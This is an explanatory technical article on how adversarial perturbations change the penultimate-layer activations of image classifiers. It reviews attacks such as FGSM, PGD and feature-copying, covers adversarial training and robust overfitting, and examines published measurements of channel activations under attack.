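# How adversarial perturbations shift penultimate-layer activations, and whether the shift can be used to improve robustness

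## What are penultimate activations and adversarial perturbations?

An image classifier takes an image and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the parameters of these operations until the network correctly labels a large set of examples. These networks are accurate on ordinary photographs, but carefully chosen changes to the pixels, each too small to notice, can usually make them output a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after each pixel was changed by about the smallest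 step an 8-bit image can store.

The perturbation also changes the numbers the network computes between the pixels and the label. The penultimate activations are the last set of these numbers before the class scores. They have attracted particular attention because some researchers think a defender could detect or correct the change there.

### From pixels to class scores

It helps to cut the network in two. The first part, the feature extractor, contains all the layers but one and turns an image x into a vector of numbers z. The second part is a single linear layer that turns z into one score per class:

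s = Wz + b

The entries of z are the penultimate activations, W is a matrix with one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The scores s are the logits, and the network outputs the class with the largest logit. The softmax function, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), can convert the logits to probabilities without changing the order of the classes.

Many experiments on this subject use ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Its convolutional layers slide small learned filters across the image, and each filter outputs a grid of numbers called a channel. A function called ReLU then replaces every negative number in the grid with zero. The last convolutional stage has 512 channels. As *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes, the network averages each channel over its grid and feeds the averages to the linear layer. These averages form z, so z has 512 entries, none of them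 negative.

Channel i therefore adds W_ki · z_i to the logit of class k. Yan and colleagues define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of the class's logit with respect to the channel's activation, which at this layer is the weight W_ki. Increasing the activation of a positively relevant channel raises the logit, while increasing that of a negatively relevant channel lowers it, or leaves it unchanged if the weight is zero.

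A change in activations under attack can mean two things. For a single image x and its perturbed version x′, it is the displacement z(x′) − z(x). For a collection of images, it is a distribution shift, meaning a difference between the distribution of activations for the attacked images and that for the natural ones. If an attack raises a channel's activation in half the images and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the channel's average stays the same even though every image's activations have changed.

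The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest logit of any other class. The model classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive, and an attack succeeds when it makes the margin negative.

### Budgets and attacks

An attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck, so researchers set a budget for how much the image can change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. This lets the attacker change every colour value in the image, but each by at most 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, about 3% of the range. The result looks at most slightly grainy, and the object stays recognisable. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, so 8/255 is best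 read as a convention.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear argument to explain why such small perturbations can be enough. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. An attacker who moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so at ε = 8/255 the sum can change by about 96m, as much as if 96 inputs of average weight had moved across their entire range. Real networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are linear enough for the same thing to happen.

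Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), follows directly from the argument. Let L be the loss, normally the cross-entropy −log p_y, which is large when the network gives the true class y a low probability. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one full-sized step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

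x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which clips any colour value outside the budget back to its edge. The attacker often starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-20 means PGD with twenty steps. *Less is More* (Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues, 2021) uses a typical configuration of ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, with ten steps during training and twenty in testing.

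Some evidence suggests that PGD is good at finding perturbations that raise the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended in many different places but at very similar loss values, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This was reasonable for the networks they examined, but it has not held for every defence since.

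An attack can fail partly because of the loss it optimises. Carlini and Wagner compared seven attack objectives, and cross-entropy, the one earlier work had mostly suggested, performed worst. Its gradient averaged about 2⁻²⁰ around the natural image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so an attack that starts at the natural image has almost no gradient to follow. They chose an objective that uses the logits directly. In its untargeted form, the attacker reduces the margin until it is negative. A parameter κ lets the attacker require the wrong class to win by at least κ. In result tables, "CW" with a fixed budget often means PGD run on this margin loss, which is how Mądry and colleagues used it.

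### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack perturbs them within a stated budget. A better attack can only lower robust accuracy, so a published figure is an upper bound on the true one. This bound can be very loose. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded on every image they tried.

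Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker knows neither, and must either work from the network's outputs or train a substitute network, attack that, and hope the perturbation transfers. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack to defeat it.

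White-box access is worth little if the gradients are useless, a failure that goes by the name of gradient masking. A very simple case needs no clever defence at all. Suppose a network gives the true class a logit of 3 and the only other class a logit of 2. The wrong class gets a probability of about 0.27, and the cross-entropy gradient is healthy. Now multiply all the logits by 1,000. Every image keeps its label, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the wrong class's probability is now around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, and the true class's probability rounds to one. The gradient of the cross-entropy is

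∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇s_y + Σ_{k≠y} p_k ∇s_k

and every term in it vanishes. PGD receives a gradient of zero and stays where it started, and the network looks robust.

Something close to this happens in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.30%. A strong version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy only to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective.

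Another warning sign is that a network resists white-box attacks better than black-box ones, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) mentions this pattern in networks trained on FGSM examples and attributes it to gradient masking.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such mistakes harder. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

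- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls and restarting from the best point so far;
- the same algorithm on a rescaled margin loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes (the margin is divided by a difference between other logits, so multiplying all the logits by a constant makes no difference);
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
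- Square Attack, a black-box random search that makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. AutoAttack uses the same settings for every network, so it is not an adaptive attack, and a defence with unusual components can still need an attack built specifically for it.

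### Training against attacks

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed images instead of natural ones. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and in the outer minimization, the defender looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low despite it. In practice, the training program runs PGD against the current network for each batch of images, updates the parameters on the perturbed batch, and repeats with new perturbations. Using FGSM for the inner step takes less compute, but at larger perturbation budgets it produced networks with no resistance to PGD.

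Adversarial training makes a network much more robust but substantially lowers its clean accuracy. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a normally trained ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20, while an adversarially trained one had 46.6%. Mądry and colleagues used a wider network, which reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training. With adversarial training, it scored as follows.

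| Attack on the adversarially trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, white-box | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, white-box | 45.8% |
| Margin loss, 30 steps, white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD-7, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD-7, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |

White-box attacks do more damage than transferred ones, and attacks with more steps do more damage than those with fewer, as expected in a sound evaluation. Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on a network from this line of work and measured 44.04% accuracy, not far below its accuracy under PGD.

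Two variants are common baselines. TRADES splits the error on perturbed images into the error on natural images and a "boundary error", which comes from images that the network labels correctly until they are perturbed, and trains the network to reduce both. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduces friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD when the network first makes a mistake or shortly after. This reduces clean accuracy less than training on the worst perturbation PGD can find.

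Too many epochs (passes through the data) of adversarial training can make a model much less robust, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In ordinary training, more epochs rarely hurt accuracy on new images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust error on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of adversarial training, even as the loss on the training images kept falling. They named this effect robust overfitting and also found it on three other datasets and with TRADES, whose robust error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end.

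Adversarial training has at least two robust accuracies, one for the last checkpoint and one for the best, and the gap between them can account for all of a new method's apparent improvement. Rice and colleagues showed that plain adversarial training, stopped at the right moment, matched the 43.4% robust error that had made TRADES look like a substantial improvement. Comparing a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's last one inflates the new method's advantage by several points. Even a fair comparison of last checkpoints can favor a method merely because it overfits less, which is a real benefit but one that early stopping also provides.

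The gap varies with the setup. For their adversarially trained ResNet-18, Ozfatura and colleagues measured 47.33% at the last checkpoint and 49.3% at the best on CIFAR-10, and 23.87% and 28.61%, respectively, on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. They picked the best checkpoint using a separate set of 1,000 images. For the comparison with TRADES, Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick theirs, which slightly inflates the result.

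### The claim about penultimate activations

Ozfatura and colleagues write that an adversarial example significantly changes the distribution of a network's penultimate activations compared with the natural image, and that "detecting and regulating these variations" can improve robust accuracy. They support both points by citing Bai and colleagues (2021) and Yan and colleagues, who reweight channels by their importance for the predicted classes. Ozfatura and colleagues instead mask or suppress activations that look unstable under small changes to the particular image.

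Observing that adversarial perturbations shift the penultimate activations z takes different evidence from showing that the shift can be used to improve robustness, which is a claim about cause and effect. Researchers who compare the activations of natural and attacked images mostly use PGD or similar attacks. PGD's objective is only to raise the loss, and it includes no term for keeping z similar to the activations of natural images. An attacker who knew that a defence inspected or corrected z could add such a term. If the shift is just a by-product of the usual attacks, this attacker can remove it, and a defence that relies on it will fail. A shift that no successful attack could avoid would be a much more reliable basis for a defence.

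## Does a successful attack have to move the penultimate activations?

A successful attack on a single image has to move the penultimate activations z, because the last layer computes the logits from z alone, with fixed weights. Those weights also determine the minimum distance z has to move. But whether attacked images stand out among natural ones depends on what the attacker optimises.

### The shortest displacement that changes the label

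Suppose the network correctly gives an image the class y, and an attacker wants class k instead. Let w_y and w_k be the rows of W for the two classes. The gap between their logits is

s_y − s_k = (w_y − w_k) · z + b_y − b_k

The attack replaces z with z′, which changes the gap by (w_y − w_k) · (z′ − z). For k to draw level with y, this change must cancel the whole original gap. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

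‖z′ − z‖ ≥ (s_y − s_k) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

If any wrong label will do, the attacker needs only the smallest of these values over all k other than y.

Take a network with three channels, two classes and no constants b. Let z = (2.0, 1.0, 0.2), w_cat = (1.0, 0.5, −0.5) and w_dog = (−0.5, 0.5, 1.0). The logits are 2.4 for "cat" and −0.3 for "dog", a gap of 2.7. The difference between the weight rows is (1.5, 0, −1.5), which has length 2.12, so z has to move by at least 2.7 / 2.12 ≈ 1.27 to close the gap. The shortest such move ends at (1.1, 1.0, 1.1), where both logits equal 1.05. The first channel, which supports "cat", falls by 0.9, and the third, which opposes it, rises by 0.9. The second channel does not change, because it adds the same amount to both logits.

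The bound doesn't determine which channels move. Lowering the first channel alone from 2.0 to 0.2 also produces a tie, and so does raising the third alone from 0.2 to 2.0. Both changes are larger (1.8 instead of 1.27), but an attacker able to move the activations that far could use either, and a defence that monitored only the first channel would miss an attack that changed only the third.

The figure of 1.27 is most useful when compared with the ordinary spread of activations among natural images, because it depends on the scale of z. Doubling every entry of z and halving every weight doubles the bound but leaves all the logits unchanged. The bound also does not account for whether any image within the budget produces the required z′, so a real attack may have to move z much further, or may fail.

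### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Talk of a "shift" in the activations can refer to any of these claims:

- An attack that changes an image's label causes a displacement. The bound makes this necessary.
- There is a distribution shift between attacked and natural images. This depends on the attack. If an attacker moved every cat onto the activations of some natural dog, and every dog onto those of some natural cat, each z would move but the overall distribution could stay the same.
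- Attacked images that the network labels "dog" have different activations from natural images that it labels "dog". This depends on the attack too, and it is what a detector needs, because a detector sees z and the label but not the original image.

The model's label is a function of z, so if z is distributed differently for clean and attacked images labelled "dog", it is also distributed differently for clean and attacked images overall. The reverse doesn't hold, because an attack that made the model label most images "bird" would change the overall distribution even if every attacked image labelled "bird" had the activations of an ordinary bird image.

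A comparison of successfully attacked cat images with correctly labelled natural ones has to show a difference, because the two groups are on opposite sides of the decision boundary. A large gap between them is therefore no evidence that a detector would work.

In the three-channel example, suppose that the activations of natural dog images cluster around (0.3, 1.0, 2.0). An attack that stops at the tie leaves z about 1.2 away from the cluster, where a detector might flag it. An attacker with a large enough budget can continue to the centre of the cluster, moving z about 2.5 in total, where it looks like a typical dog's.

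### Copying another image's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, built an attack that does this deliberately. It starts from a source image x_s and a guide image x_g, normally of another class, and solves

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x_s‖∞ < δ

This objective doesn't use class labels. The attacked image has to look like the source to a person while its activations resemble the guide's. Most of the experiments used Caffenet, an early classifier for ImageNet photographs, whose penultimate layer has 4,096 entries. The usual δ was 10 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, slightly more than the standard CIFAR-10 budget.

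In a test on 100 random source-guide pairs, Caffenet gave the attacked image the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's. The next table shows the distance between the attacked image's activations and the guide's, divided by the original distance between the source's and the guide's.

| Layer whose activations the attack copies | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
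| Second convolutional layer | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Penultimate layer | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Penultimate layer, random orthonormal weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At δ = 10 the attack removes about 88% of the distance at the penultimate layer, but only about a third at the second convolutional layer. It does equally well at the penultimate layer of an untrained network with random orthonormal weights, so Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be partly responsible.

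Closeness to one guide doesn't prove that the activations look natural, so they also checked the neighbouring activations. In 71% of cases, the attacked image and its guide had the same three nearest neighbours. They then fitted a simple Gaussian model to some of the guide's neighbours, and the attacked activations fitted it about as well as natural ones did. In the same kind of test, activations from an older attack that optimised only the label looked out of place, although both attacks changed the label.

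This is strong evidence that misclassification doesn't require either kind of distribution shift. It also limits any defence that uses z alone. If z(x′) equals z(x_g) exactly, every function of z gives the same output for both images, so no detector can separate them and no correction can label both correctly. With 12% of the distance left, a defence could in principle separate the two, but only by reacting to a small difference that doesn't look unusual.

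It is unclear how far this applies to the networks in most later work. Caffenet had no defence, and its input has 154,587 colour values, about fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. On CIFAR-10 and on handwritten digits, the attack worked for some images, but for others Sabour and colleagues had to raise δ until traces of the guide became visible. Copying the activations of early layers is also hard. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), a similar attack on the first layer often produced images whose class was ambiguous even to a person, so those images hardly count as successful attacks.

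An attacker doesn't need a particular guide image either. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) modelled how each class's activations are distributed at a hidden layer and used those distributions to build an attack. At the time, the attack gave the best results for targeted attacks that transfer to unseen, undefended ImageNet classifiers.

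### Where ordinary attacks land

PGD on the cross-entropy loss pushes an image away from its true class, with no explicit destination in z. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the image usually moves far past the decision boundary rather than stopping in an empty region just beyond it.

They studied networks that show neural collapse, an unusually simple arrangement of natural activations that can appear when training continues long after a network labels every training image correctly. The activations of each class gather tightly around their mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them (about 96° with ten classes), and each row of W points along the mean of its class. The network then picks the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

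Su and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG network (an older convolutional design) on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, then attacked the training images with ten-step PGD at 8/255. The arrangement disappeared when they grouped the attacked images by true class, although random noise of similar size hardly disturbed it. When they grouped the images by predicted class instead, each group's mean activation pointed in nearly the same direction as that class's mean for unattacked images. They called this "cluster leaping".

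An average of this kind can mislead. Suppose every attacked image had moved only halfway, to the boundary between its old class and its new one, leaving it about 48° from the new class's mean. If the images in a group came evenly from the nine other classes, their sideways components would cancel, and the group's mean would still point exactly at the new class. Su and colleagues also ran a targeted version of the experiment that avoids this problem. They turned every image of class 1 into class 2, every image of class 2 into class 3, and so on, so each group came from a single class and the sideways components could not cancel. The attack always succeeded, and the directions still matched.

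In a perfectly collapsed network, the boundary is halfway between two class means, so an attack that moved activations all the way from one mean to the other would move them about twice as far as the lower bound requires. The actual move wasn't quite complete. The means of the attacked groups had unequal lengths, and the activations within each group were more scattered than those of natural images. A detector could use these differences to catch ordinary PGD attacks. It is less clear how much of the differences would remain on new images, because neural collapse largely fails to appear on test images even without an attack.

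Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, concluded nearly the opposite, that attacks on an undefended network produce new kinds of activation instead of imitating another class. They took channel activations from single positions in a ResNet-50's grids and plotted them with t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points on a page so that close neighbours stay together. After the last convolutional block, natural and attacked activations barely overlapped.

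The two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Su and colleagues compared the directions of class averages, which would miss a consistent difference in length or spread, and such a difference could be enough to separate two clouds of points in a t-SNE plot. The plots also show activations before the network averages them into z, and t-SNE distorts distances, so points that look far apart in a plot may not be far apart in the network.

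In adversarially trained networks, Siddiqui and Breuel found that the two distributions nearly coincided. They infer that the attacks that still succeed probably move activations within the natural distribution, and that detectors designed for undefended networks would fail on these networks. This is plausible, but many attacks on such networks don't succeed, so a plot of all attacked images is weak evidence about the successful attacks.

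### How a small change grows through the layers

A change of about 3% in each colour value has to become a displacement that reaches the decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant of a layer f limits how much the layer can enlarge a change. It is the smallest L for which ‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for every pair of inputs a and b. ReLU has a constant of 1, so it never enlarges anything. For a chain of n layers the constants multiply:

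‖z(x′) − z(x)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_n · ‖x′ − x‖

Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could enlarge a change up to 58 times.

If this upper limit on the displacement is smaller than the lower bound on what a new label requires, no attack within the budget can succeed. A budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of at most 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74. If the cat in the earlier example were a CIFAR-10 image, it would be safe from every attack within this budget as long as the product of the constants was below 1.27 / 1.74 ≈ 0.73. For ordinary networks the product is usually far too large to guarantee anything. It assumes that the change is in the worst possible direction at every layer, which rarely happens by chance.

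But an attack searches for such directions. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measures the size of the change in each layer's output relative to the size of the original output. Adversarial perturbations caused larger relative changes than random noise, and PGD caused much larger ones than FGSM.

The growth may be uneven across the network. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) reports that in adversarially trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet models, the filters of the first two layers have much larger Lipschitz constants than the rest. It conjectures that these two layers are mainly responsible for passing perturbations on. Filter constants alone can't establish this, because these networks also have normalisation steps that rescale each layer's output, so a large filter constant may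 have little effect on the next layer's input.

### Are the early layers responsible?

Siddiqui and Breuel tested the early layers more directly by replacing parts of trained networks. They divided VGG and ResNet models into six modules, reset some of the modules to untrained weights, and retrained only those, keeping the others fixed. They used adversarial training for the reset modules if the original network was conventionally trained, and conventional training if it was adversarially trained. They then measured robust accuracy with PGD-200.

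Adversarially retraining the early modules of a conventional network on CIFAR-10 made it robust, but retraining only the late ones didn't. Conventionally retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network destroyed its robustness, with little effect on clean accuracy. When Siddiqui and Breuel repeated the experiment layer by layer in a ResNet-18, the first layer brought the largest gain and the benefit levelled off after about seven layers. On ImageNet the middle modules mattered too, so where "early" ends depends on the dataset and the network.

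A separate experiment reset one layer at a time in a trained ResNet-50, leaving the others unchanged. Resetting an early layer of a conventionally trained network tended to make it more robust. Siddiqui and Breuel take this as further evidence that training makes the early layers vulnerable. This evidence is weaker than the retraining evidence, because a reset also disrupts the computation that the attack exploits and usually lowers clean accuracy a lot.

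Several later results support this. In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025), cancelling an attack's effects in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while cancelling them only in the last layers left accuracy near zero. *DeepProv* (2025), which repairs trained networks layer by layer, also reports the largest gains from early layers. *Adversarial Robustness through the Lens of Convolutional Filters* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2022) compared 71 robust models with conventionally trained versions of the same architectures. Most of the robust models had many first-layer filters that, together with ReLU, act as thresholds and can remove small perturbations. But the filters in the deepest layers also differed strongly, so adversarial training doesn't change only the early layers.

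Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022) ran a similar retraining study in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, but their accuracy results are weaker than the title suggests. When they kept the first quarter of an adversarially trained ResNet and retrained the rest conventionally, robust accuracy was no higher than a conventional network's. The loss under attack did fall, because the network was less confident in its wrong answers. They argue that loss is the better measure when accuracy is close to zero. That is reasonable for tracking small effects, but rescaling the logits also changes the loss, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean the network is closer to resisting the attack.

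Measurements of the information each layer retains about the image seem to contradict the early-layer account. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a ResNet152 with a linear classifier attached to each intermediate layer. When an attack at 8/255 fooled the full network, the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in the very last layers. *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer* reports the same pattern for this type of network. Su and colleagues also found that natural and attacked images were nearly indistinguishable in the early layers by their measures of collapse, whereas Siddiqui and Breuel's plots showed substantial differences after the first block. A classifier that picked the nearest class mean in an early layer still labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly.

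These early-layer classifiers weren't the target of the attack, so their accuracy shows that the perturbation transfers poorly to them, not that they are robust. Attacking an early layer of the ResNet152 directly makes that layer's classifier fail too. The two sets of results are also compatible. A perturbation can pass through the early layers as a small disturbance that barely affects the evidence for the true class, and the later layers can then amplify it until the label changes. Retraining the early layers would block such a disturbance, even though the disturbance hardly affects a classifier attached to them.

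It is doubtful that a network's lack of robustness can be blamed on a single layer. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer*, point out that if a layer is injective, meaning that it never maps two different inputs to the same output, then later layers can in principle undo any harm it does. So although Siddiqui and Breuel could not make a network robust by retraining its late layers, a repair that training didn't find may still exist. This argument doesn't cover the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, because z has far fewer entries than the image. Different images must therefore share the same z, and a defence that starts there can't recover what distinguished them.

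## What changes in the activations have been measured?

Most of the measurements of z under attack come from two papers published in 2021. Both compare how natural and PGD-attacked images activate each channel of a convolutional network, and both base a defence on the difference. Their main finding is that attacked images activate many channels that natural images of the same class rarely activate. It is less clear why this happens, or how much of it an attacker could avoid.

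### Larger and more even activations

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG16 on CIFAR-10, both normally and adversarially, and attacked the test images with PGD-20. They compared z for the natural and attacked images in two ways.

One measured change is in magnitude, a channel's average activation over the test images. In normally trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks, channels generally had higher magnitudes on attacked images than on natural ones. Adversarial training narrowed this gap by lowering the activations on attacked images. VGG16 had many more channels at zero than ResNet-18, but both networks showed the same pattern.

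Larger activations don't change a label by themselves, because doubling z only doubles every logit (ignoring the constants b). But once an image is on the wrong side of the decision boundary, doubling z also doubles the wrong class's lead over the correct class, which raises the cross-entropy loss. PGD keeps raising the loss until its last step, so it may well end at large activations even when smaller ones would have produced the same wrong label. The extra magnitude is probably a by-product of PGD's objective, and an attack that stopped at the boundary might increase the activations much less.

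Bai and colleagues also counted how many images of one class activated each channel. A channel counted as active if its value was above 1% of the largest value among all 512 channels. They then sorted the channels by how often natural images activated them.

In the normally trained ResNet-18, the attack made this profile more even by activating the channels that natural images often activated less frequently and the rarely activated ones more frequently. Bai and colleagues report the same pattern across classes. Adversarial training brought the profiles for natural and attacked images close together, but attacked images still activated some of the rarely used channels, roughly the 350th to the 500th. Some of this activity also remained in networks trained with TRADES and with MART, a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified images differently from correctly classified ones.

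They repeated the frequency count on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on ImageNet.

| Dataset and network | Images and attack | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | One class, PGD-20 | More even under attack | Profiles close, but channels 350–500 still active under attack |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | One class, PGD-20 at 8/255 | Channels 200–500 often active under attack | Channels 250–400 often active under attack |
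| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 5,900 dog images, PGD-30 at 16/255 | More even under attack | Profiles closer, but frequencies still higher under attack |

The ImageNet test used twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and grouped many dog breeds together, so the size of its effect can't be compared with those in the other tests. But it shows that the pattern isn't limited to small images or an 18-layer network.

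The 1% threshold is arbitrary, so Bai and colleagues also tried 0.5% and 5%. The profiles became somewhat noisier or lost some of their weakest channels, but kept their general shape. Bai and colleagues ran this check only on adversarially trained networks, so their results don't show how much the threshold matters in normally trained ones, where the attack changes the profile most.

### Are the extra channels redundant?

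Bai and colleagues call the rarely active channels redundant because they contribute little to predicting the class. These channels may instead belong to other classes.

In a hypothetical network with 500 channels, each of ten classes has 50 channels of its own, and a natural airplane image activates only the 50 airplane channels. An attack then makes each airplane image perfectly imitate one of the other nine classes, with the images spread evenly among them. Each of the 450 other channels is now active in about 11% of the attacked images, and the airplane channels are active in none. This frequency profile is much flatter than the natural one, but only because it averages over images that imitate different classes. Each attacked image still activates exactly 50 channels, as a natural image does.

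This account fits the "cluster leaping" that Su and colleagues observed, where PGD moved images most of the way to another class's activations. But it can't be the whole explanation, because mixing classes in this way doesn't change the average number of active channels per image, and Bai and colleagues found that channels in the adversarially trained ResNet-152 were generally active more often under attack. Mixing also doesn't explain the higher activation magnitudes.

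The sorting also exaggerates the flattening. The plot orders channels from most to least often activated by natural images, so almost any change to the profile will lower the channels at the left and raise those at the far right. An attack that only shuffled these frequencies among the channels at random would also appear to flatten the profile.

### Sorting channels by relevance

Yan and colleagues also used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and PGD-20. They avoided the sorting problem by ordering the channels by their weight for the true class in the last linear layer, from most positive to most negative. This order doesn't depend on the activations being compared, and it shows how each change affects the true class's logit.

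In the normally trained network, natural images activated the positively relevant channels strongly and often, while attacked images tended to amplify the negatively relevant ones. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, Yan (2022) adds that attacked images under-activate the positively relevant channels.

The three-channel example from the previous section shows how this fits with the idea that the extra channels belong to other classes. The cat's activations were (2.0, 1.0, 0.2), and natural dogs clustered around (0.3, 1.0, 2.0). An attack that moves the cat to the centre of the dog cluster lowers the first channel, which is positively relevant to "cat", and raises the third, which is negatively relevant to "cat" but positively relevant to "dog". At 2.0, the third channel is over-activated compared with natural cats but ordinary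 for a dog.

Yan and colleagues' result follows partly from what an attack has to do. To lower the true class's logit, an attack must lower positively relevant channels, raise negatively relevant ones, or both. But it could also raise another class's logit without changing the true class's, so Yan and colleagues had to measure what PGD typically does.

In the adversarially trained network, the activation profiles of natural and attacked images were much closer. Attacked images activated the positively relevant channels more than in the normally trained network, and the negatively relevant channels less. But roughly 150 negatively relevant channels, from about the 350th to the 512th, were still much more active on attacked images than on natural ones. Yan and colleagues argue that this extra activity lowers the true class's score, and that suppressing it might make the network more robust.

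The direction of this effect is certain, but its size depends on each channel's extra activation multiplied by its weight, summed over all channels. Yan and colleagues plot the activations and weights separately, so their plots don't show how large the effect is. A hundred over-activated channels with weights near zero could contribute less than one over-activated channel with a large weight.

### Differences between classes

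The adversarially trained ResNet-18's robust accuracy under PGD-20 varied greatly between classes. It was 69.0% for "automobile", 25.5% for "deer" and 16.7% for "cat".

Yan and colleagues compared the activation profiles of "automobile" and "cat". For "automobile", the more active channels usually had larger weights, but for "cat", the most active channels were only moderately relevant, ranking between 26th and 125th by weight. The researchers took this as a hint that a network might become more robust if its activations matched the relevance of its channels more closely.

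The comparison doesn't show whether the mismatch makes cats easier to attack. Cats and dogs look alike, and this alone could produce both the mismatch and the vulnerability. A channel that responds to fur would be very active for cats, but it would get only a moderate weight because it barely helps to separate them from dogs. Cats would also be easy to attack, because a cat image needs to change only in the few respects that distinguish it from a dog. If the similarity is the cause, forcing the activations to match the weights wouldn't remove it.

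The differences in robust accuracy also distort the profiles, because Yan and colleagues averaged over all the test images of a class, including those on which the attack failed. For example, if a successful attack raised some channel by one unit in every class and a failed attack left it unchanged, the average rise would be 0.31 units for "automobile" and 0.83 for "cat", ignoring images that the network misclassified before the attack.

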